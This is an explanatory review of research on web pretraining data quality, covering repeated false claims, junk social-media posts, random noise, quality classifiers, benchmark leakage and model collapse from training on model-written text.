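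In a test with Wikipedia paragraphs, half of the training text had consistent substitutions, such as "Japan" for every "France". The models preferred the true paragraph only 46% to 49% of the time. The one exception to the pattern was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem. The models preferred the correct solutions in that case, and Krestnikov can't fully explain why. The models were small, and most of the evidence comes from artificial mathematics. A model trained on the whole web might reject some consistent errors because they conflict with other things it has learned.

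The result is still a reason to worry about mass-produced text, which tends to repeat the same errors. If a content-farm article says that a plant cures colds, a hundred spun copies will mostly say so too, and so will its machine translations. A person counting sources would treat all of these as one, but each page counts separately in training. Pages written by the same language model may also share its mistakes, even when their publishers are unconnected. Propaganda networks, which a later section discusses, publish the same claims on many sites.

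Deduplication is more useful against this harm because it removes exact copies that would otherwise reinforce a false claim, though it rarely catches spun copies or translations.

### Do larger models or later training correct errors?

Gu and colleagues found that larger models need fewer repetitions to learn a fact, and nothing in their analysis limits this to true facts. So a larger model should know more of the obscure truths that junk crowds out, but it may also learn more obscure errors. In Krestnikov's experiments, size did not help against consistent errors. In models from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the share for the correct solution stayed between 49% and 51% when errors followed the false rule, and between 54% and 57% when they were random.

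More pretraining does not reliably help either. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests whether models follow what is true or what merely sounds true. The researchers showed models examples of obvious truths and falsehoods, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", then asked about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. As pretraining went on, the models switched back and forth between following the truth and what sounded true.

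Continual pretraining (further next-token training of a finished model) can teach a model missing facts if it repeats them often enough. Gu and colleagues trained an existing 410-million-parameter model further on a mix that included real Wikipedia biographies. The model learned up to 20 times as many facts when they added short summaries of each person's name, birth date and occupation while keeping the biographies' total share of the mix the same. They had to stop some of the other runs early because the model was getting worse at predicting ordinary text.

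Replacing a falsehood a model has learned is a different task, with less evidence about it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 both still produced "vegetative electron microscopy" after further training as assistants. Developers could delete every page containing the phrase before training the next model, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that this would also delete the articles explaining that it is nonsense.

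## How do junk text and its removal change reasoning and other skills?

Junk text might harm a skill, such as solving a science problem in steps, less than it harms recall of obscure facts. A model can miss an obscure fact because too few pages mention it, but a skill doesn't depend on any particular page. Researchers have tested the effect on skills both by adding junk to training text and by removing it.

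### Training finished models on junk posts

The best-known experiment on adding junk is *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025), in which Xing, Hong and colleagues continued pretraining four already trained models on 1.2 million tokens of Twitter/X posts, about as much text as ten novels. The models were Meta's Llama 3 8B and three of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each model then went through a short round of instruction tuning, in which it learned from examples of requests and answers.

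The researchers defined junk in two ways. Under the first, junk posts were short (up to about 30 tokens) and popular (a score above 500, based on likes, reposts and similar reactions), while control posts were longer than 100 tokens and drew little reaction. Under the second, a GPT model labelled posts as junk if they contained conspiracy theories, clickbait, spam-like repetition or boasts about a perfect life, among other things, and the control posts were accurate and thoughtful. The researchers made the junk and control sets the same size and mixed them in different proportions.

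The table gives Llama's scores on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science test, when the researchers asked it to write out its reasoning. It also gives scores on RULER, which tests whether a model can find and combine details in a long text. Without any training on posts, Llama scored 77.2 on ARC-Challenge and 93.9 on RULER.

| Share of junk | ARC-Challenge, junk chosen by popularity and length | ARC-Challenge, junk chosen by content | RULER, junk chosen by popularity and length | RULER, junk chosen by content |
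| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 72.1 | 76.6 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 77.6 | 89.7 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 77.3 | 80.0 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 77.6 | 79.0 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 86.2 |

Short, popular posts did steadily more damage as their share of the training data grew. Junk posts chosen by content did harm only when they made up all of the data. When one fifth of the data was control posts, the junk no longer harmed reasoning.

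Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort Llama's wrong answers by type of mistake. After training on short, popular posts, Llama skipped the reasoning in 84% of its wrong answers. This was the main fault whatever the model had trained on, at over 70% of failures, but the junk made it more common. The junk lowered Llama's score by 14.9 points relative to the control posts when the researchers asked for written reasoning, but by only 4.6 points when they didn't. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from how the model answers. People don't work through problems in posts of 30 tokens, so a model trained on such posts learns to give short answers.

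Length doesn't fully explain the decline. The gap between junk and control was 10 points when the team sorted posts by length alone, and 16.6 points when they sorted by popularity alone. The model never sees how popular a post was, so popular posts must differ in their wording or content. Xing and colleagues found their short, popular posts were angrier and more negative than the control posts, but they don't claim this caused the decline.

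The safety results are harder to interpret. On AdvBench, which measures whether a model goes along with harmful requests, Llama's risk score was 61.4 out of 100 before the experiment. It rose to 88.8 after training on short, popular posts and to 68.0 after training on their controls. But when posts were chosen by content, the thoughtful controls raised it to 83.8, almost as much as the junk did (84.4). Earlier research found that further training on harmless text can weaken a model's refusals, and that may have happened here too.

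The personality scores, which come from a multiple-choice test about what the model would do in various situations, are even more erratic. Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training only on short, popular posts. That result attracted a lot of attention, but the score also rose to 39.7 after training on the control posts. When the team chose junk by content, the score was 25.8 with no junk, 9.3 with 80% junk and 46.1 with 100%. The larger Qwen 2.5 model never scored above 2.6 with any mixture. Scores that vary this much probably don't measure a stable trait.

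Xing and colleagues also tried to repair the damage. Junk training had lowered Llama's ARC-Challenge score by 20 points, and after extra instruction tuning on almost five times as many tokens as the junk, the score was still 17.3 points below its starting level. Further pretraining on ordinary web text helped less. The researchers conclude that the decline is deeply ingrained. However, the 50,000 tuning examples averaged only about 120 tokens each, so they were poorly suited to teaching a model to reason at length again.

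### How far the "Brain Rot" result reaches

Some of the decline would have happened with almost any text. When Xing and colleagues replaced the posts with C4, the lightly filtered web dataset, Llama's ARC-Challenge score with written reasoning fell from 77.2 to 66.6, more than half the drop caused by the worst junk. A random sample of posts lowered it to 66.8. Scores on the long-text tests fell only a little with C4 (to 90.3) but much further with random posts (to 76.4), so that part of the damage does seem to come from training on posts.

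The size of the effect also depends on the model. On the same reasoning test, training on short, popular posts instead of the control posts lowered the scores of the two larger Qwen models by about 4 points and Llama's by 15. A much bigger Llama, with 70 billion parameters, lost 5 points on ARC-Challenge without written reasoning, and the 8B version lost 6, so the larger size helped little. The effect also depends on how far each training step moves the model's parameters. Making the steps ten times smaller shrank the gap between junk and control on RULER from 18.7 points to 4.3, but barely changed the gap on ARC-Challenge without written reasoning.

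The experiment's main limitation as evidence about web spam is that the models were trained on concentrated junk at the very end of their training, whereas pretraining mixes junk with better text throughout. The experiment's results suggest that this difference matters a lot, since a mixture with a 20% share of the worst junk lowered Llama's reasoning score by less than a point. Short posts also have little in common with spun articles or content-farm guides, which may run to hundreds of words. The definition of junk by content comes closer to web spam, and it produced the weaker effects.

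No other group seems to have published a replication. The experiment is decent evidence that further training a finished model on a small set of short posts, with no other text mixed in, can make it worse at reasoning. That should worry developers who update models on fresh social media text. The experiment is much weaker evidence about the effect of a few percent of spam in a web crawl.

### Why random noise does so little

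Text with no meaning seems surprisingly harmless in pretraining. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained 124-million-parameter models, the size of the smallest GPT-2, from scratch on a web dataset. They had added random tokens to the dataset to imitate the gibberish that crawlers pick up from broken pages.

When noise made up 5% of the data, the models' loss on clean text rose by 0.2%. At 20% noise, it rose by about 1%. For a model with a loss of 3, a 1% rise takes perplexity from 20.1 to 20.7. Part of the increase arose because the noisy runs included less clean text in the same number of training steps. When the researchers allowed for that, the increase was smaller.

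Ru and colleagues explain this by the fact that clean text never begins like gibberish. After a few random tokens, a model can predict that more will follow, so what it learns about gibberish has almost no effect on its predictions elsewhere. It also has very little to learn, since the best prediction for a random token spreads probability over nearly the whole vocabulary. Allen-Zhu and Li's special token, which marked useful biographies and so reduced the damage from junk ones, probably worked similarly.

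The noise did not noticeably reduce the models' usefulness either. On four tests of sorting texts by topic or sentiment, models pretrained with no noise averaged 71.2%, and those with 20% noise averaged 71.3%. A different kind of noise, drawn from a narrow band of the vocabulary, lowered scores by 1.4 points when the researchers read out the model's answer with the simplest method, but did not lower them when they used a slightly more complex one. None of these tests requires reasoning, and the models were far too small to do much of it.

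Timing may explain part of the difference between the two studies, since Ru and colleagues mixed in their noise from the start and Xing and colleagues added their posts at the end. The studies therefore don't show that gibberish is safe and tweets are dangerous. Still, the kind of text probably matters, because posts are ordinary language with habits that a model can copy, unlike random tokens. By this reasoning, keyword nonsense should mostly waste training time, while fluent but shallow articles could change how a model writes and answers.

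### What filtering does to test scores

Removing junk improves models, as the small-model tests of DCLM's classifier already suggested and as we would expect if junk mostly takes up space. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) made the best comparison of filtered datasets at a larger size in *Nemotron-CC*, a paper on the dataset of that name they built for the chipmaker Nvidia. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. Web pages from the dataset under test supplied 73% of the tokens, and the rest was always the same mix of code, books, papers and similar sources.

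| Web text | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | HellaSwag | Average of ten tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FineWeb-Edu, pages scoring 2 or more | 42.4 | 44.7 | 25.5 | 75.4 | 53.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu, pages scoring 3 or more | 42.9 | 48.0 | 30.0 | 70.7 | 53.2 |
| DCLM | 53.4 | 47.0 | 44.1 | 76.3 | 57.0 |
| Nemotron-CC, full | 53.0 | 50.7 | 47.7 | 75.9 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron-CC, best part | 59.0 | 52.9 | 55.8 | 76.6 | 60.1 |

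The first two rows show a trade-off between skills. Raising FineWeb-Edu's cut-off from 2 to 3 raised the model's score on science questions by 3.3 points. It lowered the score by 4.7 points on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday description. The average stayed the same. A stricter educational filter evidently removes some of the text that teaches models about ordinary life.

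The gains from the best part of Nemotron-CC are just as uneven. Training on it instead of DCLM raised scores by 11.7 points on CommonsenseQA and by 4 to 6 points on MMLU and the two ARC tests. On HellaSwag and the tests of reading comprehension, pronouns and physical common sense, the difference was less than half a point. Nearly half of this part of Nemotron-CC consists of questions and answers that a language model wrote from good web pages, so the model trained on a lot of quiz-like text. The lowest CommonsenseQA score in the table, 25.5, is not far above the 20 expected from guessing among five options. Some of the improvement may therefore come from familiarity with the format.

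Filters meant to select high-quality text can also select very different pages. Su and colleagues ran the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers on the same crawl. Of the pages that at least one classifier rated as high quality, only 10% were rated as high quality by both.

Godey, Antoun and colleagues (*Gaperon*, 2025) selected web text for good writing instead. They trained a classifier on ratings of accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness, with no special weight on educational value, and used it to choose training text for French and English models with 1.5 to 24 billion parameters. The versions trained mainly on this text scored poorly on benchmarks, but when a language model judged how well they continued ordinary texts, they usually beat comparable models. The team expected the filter to lower benchmark scores somewhat, but notes that its training software and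 data mix may also have contributed.

### Why filtering helps

As the section on filters explained, Nait Saada and colleagues argue that a classifier helps mostly by removing bad text, not by finding pages like its good examples. Their best evidence is a comparison with a selection method that tries to match the good examples as closely as possible. They used OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with answers by GPT models, as the good examples. The model trained on the matching method's selection was better at predicting OpenOrca, but the model trained on the classifier's selection did better on science questions. If similarity to the good examples were what helped, the first model should have done better on both.

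Nait Saada and colleagues also report that training on filtered web text can work better than training on the good examples used to define the filter. Such example sets are usually too small to train on, so the researchers made a large one from the 20% of a web crawl ranked most similar to OpenOrca. They then trained a new classifier with this set as its good examples and kept only the top 1% of the crawl. A model trained on the 1% scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the 20%.

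This result is less paradoxical than it sounds, because the good set was itself a loosely filtered crawl, so the experiment mainly compares a strict filter with a lenient one. The result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that filtering works by removing the worst text, since most of that text should already have been removed with the bottom 80%. That explanation works only if the "worst" text includes many mediocre pages.

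Another experiment tested whether removing bad text makes training more efficient. The researchers scrambled the words in some documents, trained models on mixtures with different shares of scrambled text, and tested each model on every mixture. A model trained on a cleaner mixture usually predicted a dirtier one better than a model trained on the dirtier one did, except when the cleaner mixture had no scrambled text.

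This result could not occur with perfect training, because no other data would then prepare a model for a mixture better than the mixture itself. Real training stops early and takes imperfect steps, and scrambled documents waste some of those steps. The researchers projected that the advantage would narrow with longer training, which fits Ru and colleagues' finding that noise does little lasting harm.

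However, models trained on pages that a classifier scored highly were not generally better at predicting low-scoring pages. The low-scoring pages must therefore contain something that the high-scoring ones lack, such as other subjects or styles. Unlike deleting gibberish, deleting readable pages with low scores removes whatever a model could have learned from them.

### Strict filtering and repeated data

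DCLM and FineWeb-Edu discard about 90% of the text that reaches their classifiers. Su and colleagues object that this leaves too little for a long training run. By 2024, Meta was training even its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens. Without near-copies, DCLM shrinks from 3.8 trillion tokens to about 1.0 trillion, and FineWeb-Edu from 1.3 trillion to about 0.2 trillion.

Training a model on 10 trillion tokens of web text would take 50 passes through FineWeb-Edu's unique text or 10 through DCLM's. It would take only 2.3 passes through Nemotron-CC's 4.4 trillion unique tokens from real pages. Su and colleagues cite a study by Muennighoff and others, which found that repeated text brings diminishing returns after about four passes.

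The best cut-off therefore depends on how much computing power a developer has, because that determines how many tokens the model can train on. For example, a strict filter might leave 1 trillion unique tokens and a lenient one 4 trillion. Suppose each token is worth 1.5 points from the strict filter and 1 point from the lenient one, and a third as much after the fourth pass. These weights are invented, but they show how the better filter changes with the number of training tokens (points are in trillions).

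| Length of training | Strict filter | Lenient filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 trillion tokens | 3 (2 passes) | 2 (half a pass) |
| 4 trillion tokens | 6 (4 passes) | 4 (1 pass) |
| 8 trillion tokens | 8 (8 passes) | 8 (2 passes) |
| 16 trillion tokens | 12 (16 passes) | 16 (4 passes) |

Researchers mostly compare filters in short training runs because long ones are expensive, but short runs favour strict filters. Nait Saada and colleagues deliberately kept enough text in every test to avoid repetition, so their results don't show when, in a long run, repeating strictly filtered text becomes worse than using a looser filter. They cite work by Mizrahi and colleagues (2025) on how strict a filter should be for different model and dataset sizes.

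Su and colleagues found two ways to keep more text without lowering scores. First, they accepted a page if any one of three classifiers ranked it highly. On a sample of 13 crawls, this raised the share of text counted as high quality from 11% with DCLM's classifier alone to 25%, and the average score rose from 58.4 to 59.4. Second, they stopped applying the older rules about form to pages that a classifier had rated highly. Those rules had removed 18% of the high-quality tokens, and keeping those tokens raised MMLU by 2 points.

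A model trained for 1 trillion tokens on the full Nemotron-CC matched one trained on DCLM, and Nemotron-CC has over four times as much unique text. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, about half of them from Nemotron-CC, scored 70.3 on MMLU, compared with 65.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over ten tests, it led by only half a point. The two models differed in much more than their web data, and nobody trained a model on DCLM for 15 trillion tokens for comparison, so the harm from repeating DCLM ten times or more remains an estimate.

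The full dataset also includes 1.9 trillion tokens of rewritten pages, which is another way to avoid repetition. When Su and colleagues replaced four of eight copies of their best pages with rewritten versions, the average score rose from 55.8 to 56.7.

In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for variety. They argue that filtering by a single quality score narrows the range of subjects and drops rare knowledge. One common rule also removes pages full of formulas, because it requires most characters on a page to be letters. Loosening the rules and exempting mathematics, science and code raised the share of pages that passed this stage from 33% to 87%. The team then scored the pages on several qualities, removed pages that were close in meaning, and sampled the rest for quality and variety. Models with 3 billion parameters trained on the resulting dataset scored 1.8%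 higher on average than those trained on the best earlier datasets. Because so many steps changed together, the gain can't be credited to variety alone.

### When filters favour leaked test questions

Benchmark questions end up in online study guides and on quiz sites, and crawlers copy them. A model that has trained on a question can get it right from memory. Godey and colleagues suspected that quality classifiers make this more common, because an exam question with a worked answer looks like ideal educational text.

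They tested this by hiding 35 benchmark questions, with their answers, among 99,965 ordinary web pages. Fifteen came from MMLU, ten from GSM8K (school mathematics) and ten from GPQA (graduate-level science). Four classifiers then ranked all 100,000 documents. DCLM's classifier put every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked the questions high, though less consistently. The team's own classifier, which selects for good writing, did not favour them much.

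If a filter keeps 5% of a crawl and all of the leaked questions, the questions become 20 times more common in what remains:

share after filtering = share before / 0.05 = 20 × share before.

A leaked question that made up one page in a million would then make up one page in 50,000. The researchers used a small sample of questions and presented each one as a clean, separate document. On a real page, menus and advertisements might lower a question's score.

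Real training sets are at least consistent with the idea. Godey and colleagues searched the data of two generations of OLMo, a family of open models, for the exact wording of MMLU questions. They found 1% of the questions in the first generation's data and 24% in the second's, which includes DCLM. One source was an Indian quiz site with many of the electrical engineering questions and their answers. Some matches were false positives, since a phrase like "Which of the following statements is true?" can appear in unrelated text. The two generations also differ in ways other than the filter.

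The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 6.2 points higher on the MMLU questions found in its training data than on the others. If memorization explained the whole gap, the leak would have raised its total score by about 0.24 × 6.2 = 1.5 points, compared with DCLM's 10.5-point lead over FineWeb-Edu on MMLU in Su and colleagues' test. Memorization probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because models with different training data, such as Mistral 7B, also did better on the same questions. Those questions may be easier, or they may have leaked into the other models' data too. However, the search missed copies with different formatting, so the true share of leaked questions could be higher.

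There is also evidence that leaked test questions don't have a large effect on scores. Su and colleagues point out that DCLM's developers reported a slightly higher MMLU score after removing suspected leaks from the training data. The developers also found more MMLU questions in FineWeb, which has no quality classifier, than in DCLM, even though training on DCLM gives higher scores. Su and colleagues did not remove leaked questions from Nemotron-CC, so leaks could also explain some of their own gains.

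Exact copies of test questions in the training data probably account for only a small part of the gains from filtering. An indirect effect is harder to rule out, because a filter that favours exam-like pages gives a model practice with the tests' subjects, style and format even if no test question gets through. A higher score then partly measures that practice. Godey and colleagues tested an extreme case by continuing to train their own models on data that included test questions. The models became competitive on benchmarks, including some whose questions the team had left out, but they wrote somewhat worse. Even when test questions made up as much as 75% of the mix, the models only moderately outperformed other open models.

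## Does training on text written by language models make later models collapse?

Crawlers now collect pages that language models wrote, so each new model trains partly on the output of earlier models and may pass their mistakes on to later ones. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse, though they define it in different ways. They mostly agree that models get worse if each one trains only on the previous one's output. They disagree about what happens when people keep writing too, as they do on the web.

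### When models learn only from each other

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, Nature, 2024) describes an early and a late form of collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare content. In late collapse, its output has little variety and barely resembles the original data. The researchers attribute both to three kinds of error that build up from one generation of models to the next.

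The main kind is sampling error, which occurs because a finite sample leaves things out by chance. Suppose a word makes up one token in a million, and a model writes a million tokens for its successor to learn from. The chance that the word never appears is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. If it never appears, a successor that copies the frequencies in its data will never write it, so no later generation can recover it. A word expected to appear five times has less than a 1% chance of vanishing in one round. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) showed that the time models take to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text.

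Expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the true pattern. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks may assign high probability to the values between the peaks, where there is little data. Approximation error comes from the training procedure, which can miss the best fit even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

To test this on language, Shumailov and colleagues further trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block, and trained the next model on the continuations. When they kept none of the original text after the first round, perplexity on real articles rose from 20 to 28. When they included a random 10% of the original text in every round, performance fell only slightly.

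The samples look worse than the scores. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled sentences about Revival architecture. The ninth generation listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The researchers tried penalizing repetition, but that doubled the later models' perplexity. Still, a perplexity of 28 is far better than the 115 the model scored before training on any of these articles, so the later generations had kept most of the improvement from training on real text.

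Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which probably sped up the loss of rare content. Beam search looks for continuations with a high overall probability, so it avoids unusual wording. Xie and Hu (2026) point out in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that cautious settings of this kind remove rare content from the next training set.

### Refitting a bell curve

Sampling error is easier to follow in an example without a language model. You draw *n* numbers from a bell curve, calculate their mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean), and draw *n* new numbers from a bell curve with that mean and variance. Then you repeat the process with the new numbers.

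The calculated mean is the centre of that particular sample, so the numbers lie slightly closer to it than to the true mean. The calculated variance is therefore too small on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/*n*. After *t* rounds,

expected variance = original variance × (1 − 1/*n*)^*t*.

With 100 numbers per round, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. With a million numbers per round, 99.99% is left after 100 rounds.

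Statisticians often correct this bias by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, as Shumailov and colleagues do in their proof. The expected variance then stays the same, but the variance in an individual run still shrinks toward zero. After 100 rounds with 100 numbers each, the median run has about 36% of its original variance, while a few runs in which the curve widened keep the average up. For this reason, *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should judge collapse by what happens in a single sequence of models. The average over many sequences is not much use to a developer, who trains only one.

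The mean also drifts, because each refit moves it a little at random. With the corrected variance, it typically ends up about one original standard deviation from where it started after 100 rounds of 100 numbers each. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that this drift, not the loss of variety, makes the error grow without limit in Shumailov and colleagues' proof.

### Replacing old text or adding to it

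In both examples, each round's output replaces the previous data. Real developers don't work this way, because they still have the old web pages when they train the next model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested what happens when the data accumulates.

"Is Model Collapse Inevitable?" reports experiments on small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, and the next model trained from scratch on either the new stories alone or the new stories plus all the earlier ones. When new stories replaced old ones, the loss on the original collection rose with each round, and it rose faster when the models kept more closely to their most likely words. By the eighth round, one model was writing phrases such as "Mamaing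 Grandma's possibilitant". When the stories accumulated, the loss stayed level or fell.

Accumulation also gives later models more training text, which could explain the difference. The researchers therefore tried replacing the old stories each time with a new set as large as the accumulated one. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original stories must have mattered.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for linear regression, where a model predicts a number from *d* inputs by giving each input a weight. Each round adds *T* examples whose answers come from the latest model, plus random noise with variance σ². The first model trains on real data and has an expected error of

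C = σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1).

If each batch replaces the last, every round adds another C, and the error after *n* rounds is *n* × C. If the batches accumulate, batch *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the data when it arrives. Its noise moves the weights 1/*i* as far, and because the error is squared, it adds only C/*i*²:

error = C × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²).

However many rounds there are, this sum stays below π²/6, or about 1.64.

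| Training data in each round | Error after 10 rounds | Error after 100 rounds | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newest synthetic batch only | 10 C | 100 C | None |
| Synthetic data only, in growing amounts | 2.9 C | 5.2 C | None |
| Original data and all synthetic batches | 1.55 C | 1.63 C | 1.64 C |

By round 100, real data makes up only 1% of the accumulated set, yet the error is only 63% higher than the first model's. With 100 batches of real data, the error would have fallen to about C/100. The model hasn't collapsed in the sense of getting worse without end, but the 99 batches of model-generated data haven't improved it.

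The language experiment is also a weak test of early collapse. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories at a kindergarten reading level, so the dataset had little rare content to lose. In a similar experiment with photographs of faces, the error still rose slowly even with accumulation, and the models stopped generating details such as glasses.

### Can a small share of synthetic text do harm?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much gloomier conclusion, that even 1% synthetic data can be enough to cause collapse. They also studied linear regression, but with a single round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic examples. When there are many more examples than inputs,

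error ≈ σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*².

Here *n* is the total number of examples, *p* is the synthetic share, and *c*² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic examples is from the true one. Adding data with the same synthetic share shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error stops falling at *p*²*c*². "Collapse" here means that more data no longer helps.

Because *p* is squared, a small share of synthetic data has a very small effect. Suppose σ² and *c*² are both 1. With 1% synthetic data, the error can't fall below 0.0001, and the synthetic data accounts for half of the error only once there are 10,000 examples per input. With 10%, the error can't fall below 0.01, and the synthetic data accounts for half of it at just 100 examples per input. A developer could therefore train on 1% synthetic data for a long time without noticing its effect.

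Giving the synthetic examples less weight in training doesn't remove the problem. Dohmatob and colleagues show that the best weight approaches zero as the amount of data grows, so a developer who has enough real data and can identify the synthetic examples should leave them out.

The researchers tested the idea on language by having a small GPT-2 model write children's stories, then training new models on mixtures of its stories and the original collection. Moderate shares of GPT-2's stories slowed the improvement that normally comes from more data. The researchers expect the improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment did not run long enough to show this. The original collection, BabiStories, was written by the language model Mixtral, and neither side of this dispute used human writing as the real text in its language experiments.

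The theory also predicts that larger models can be harmed more, because they fit the synthetic data's errors more closely. In a test on purely synthetic stories, larger models did better than smaller ones with up to about 10 billion tokens of training, but worse beyond about 30 billion.

### Different definitions of collapse

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions, including any rise in error, a rise without limit, the loss of rare content and the appearance of content unlike anything in the real data. In one experiment with an image model, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had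 stopped rising. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) also notes that the field has no general definition of collapse.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic decline is unlikely, because human writing stays available and developers keep improving their filters. They expect models to lose some rare content but can't say how much or how quickly. They are not neutral in this dispute, since Schaeffer was also a lead author on the accumulation study.

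One argument against total collapse is that it would take a very long time. In a simple model that only copies word frequencies, the expected number of generations until a single word is left is proportional to the amount of text in each generation. With as much text as the public web holds, that would take trillions of generations. The argument doesn't apply to the loss of rare content, since a word that appears once can vanish in the first generation.

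Image models can also fail long before they lose their variety by the usual measure. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained each image generator on the previous one's pictures. At first the generators made new images, but after several rounds they could only copy images from their training set. The generated pictures had bunched into tight clusters, although the range they covered stayed about the same. Choosing more varied pictures for each round slowed the decline. It isn't clear that language models would behave the same way.

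### What new human writing changes

Neither the accumulation study nor the original experiment added any new human text after the first round. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, worked out what happens if some arrives every time. In their simplified language model, which learns how often each token follows a given context, a share α of each round's text is new human writing and the rest comes from the previous model. If every round has the same large number of samples, the long-run error is

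error of a model trained only on human text × 1 / (1 − (1 − α)²).

With 10% new human writing, the error settles at 5.3 times that of a model trained only on human text. With 25% it is 2.3 times, and with 75% it is 1.07 times. If the amount of text also grows from round to round, the error falls toward zero for any fixed share of human writing, however small. This holds even if nobody knows which text is human.

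Bakshi and Chakraborty found that without new human writing, when the number of samples grows each round, the error of models trained on accumulated data always ends up above the first model's. They also trained small GPT-2 models on summaries of film plots. Perplexity rose sharply when each model trained only on the previous model's summaries, and changed little when the summaries accumulated. It fell in one of two experiments that added new human summaries in every round.

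This seems to contradict Dohmatob and colleagues, who found that any fixed share of synthetic data stops the error from falling. The results differ because Bakshi and Chakraborty assume a loop in which the synthetic text improves as the models writing it improve, while Dohmatob and colleagues keep its quality fixed. The web has some of both, since newer models may write better pages, but those GPT-3.5 wrote in 2023 can stay online unchanged.

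| What each model trains on | What happens | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed amount of the previous model's output | Variety disappears and error grows | Shumailov and colleagues |
| The original data and all later synthetic data | Error levels off, but more data brings no improvement | Gerstgrasser and colleagues |
| Real data with a fixed share of synthetic data of fixed quality | Error falls at first, then stops falling | Dohmatob and colleagues |
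| The previous model's output and new human data, in growing amounts | Error falls toward zero | Bakshi and Chakraborty |

Warnings about collapse often combine results from different rows of this table. Xie and Hu's review, for example, describes collapse as inevitable without real data, possible with a small share of synthetic data, and generally irreversible. Collapse is irreversible if nothing new enters the training loop, but in Bakshi and Chakraborty's model, enough new human writing repairs the damage. In the statistical model in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), training only on synthetic text always leads to collapse, and training on a mixture stays close to the original data only if the amount of synthetic text is chosen carefully.

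On the web, several companies' models learn from one another's output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network, with an arrow from each model to every model that learns from it. The paper counts a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be if trained on the same amount of natural data. Whether a model collapses depends on where the models it learns from got their own data.

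A model that trains only on synthetic text doesn't necessarily collapse if the model that wrote the text learned from a stable source, such as human writing. But a model with one stable source can still collapse if it also learns from a model that trains only on its own output. The theorems are about simple statistical models, but they suggest that the share of synthetic text alone is a poor guide to whether a model will collapse, since it doesn't show what the models that wrote the text had learned from.

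### Testing real crawls

While building FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues looked for harm in real crawls. They counted phrases that ChatGPT uses a lot, such as "delve" and "as a large language model", in each Common Crawl release. The phrases became much more common after ChatGPT came out, but small models trained on the newer crawls did not score worse on benchmarks than those trained on older ones.

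This test could only have found a large effect. The newest crawl dated from 2024, when only about one page in twenty contained LLM-written text, by Visokay and colleagues' estimates. The phrase counts show that such text was spreading but not how much of it there was, since people also write "delve" and many LLM-written pages don't contain it. The crawls also covered different sites, so an improvement in the other pages could have hidden some harm. Training two models on the same recent crawl, one with the LLM-written pages and one without, would be more informative.

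Benchmark averages can also fail to show early collapse, as they failed to show the effect of a small dose of medical misinformation in Alber and colleagues' study. The machine-written text in the 2023 and 2024 crawls came mostly from models trained on human writing, so the test covered roughly one round of training on model output, and collapse may take many.

### Rewriting web pages on purpose

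Developers also generate synthetic data on purpose, and it often helps. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, ran the largest comparison, training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. They had Mistral 7B, a small language model, rewrite some unfiltered Common Crawl pages as clear, encyclopedia-like prose and others as questions and answers. It also wrote textbook chapters from scratch on topics drawn from the crawl.

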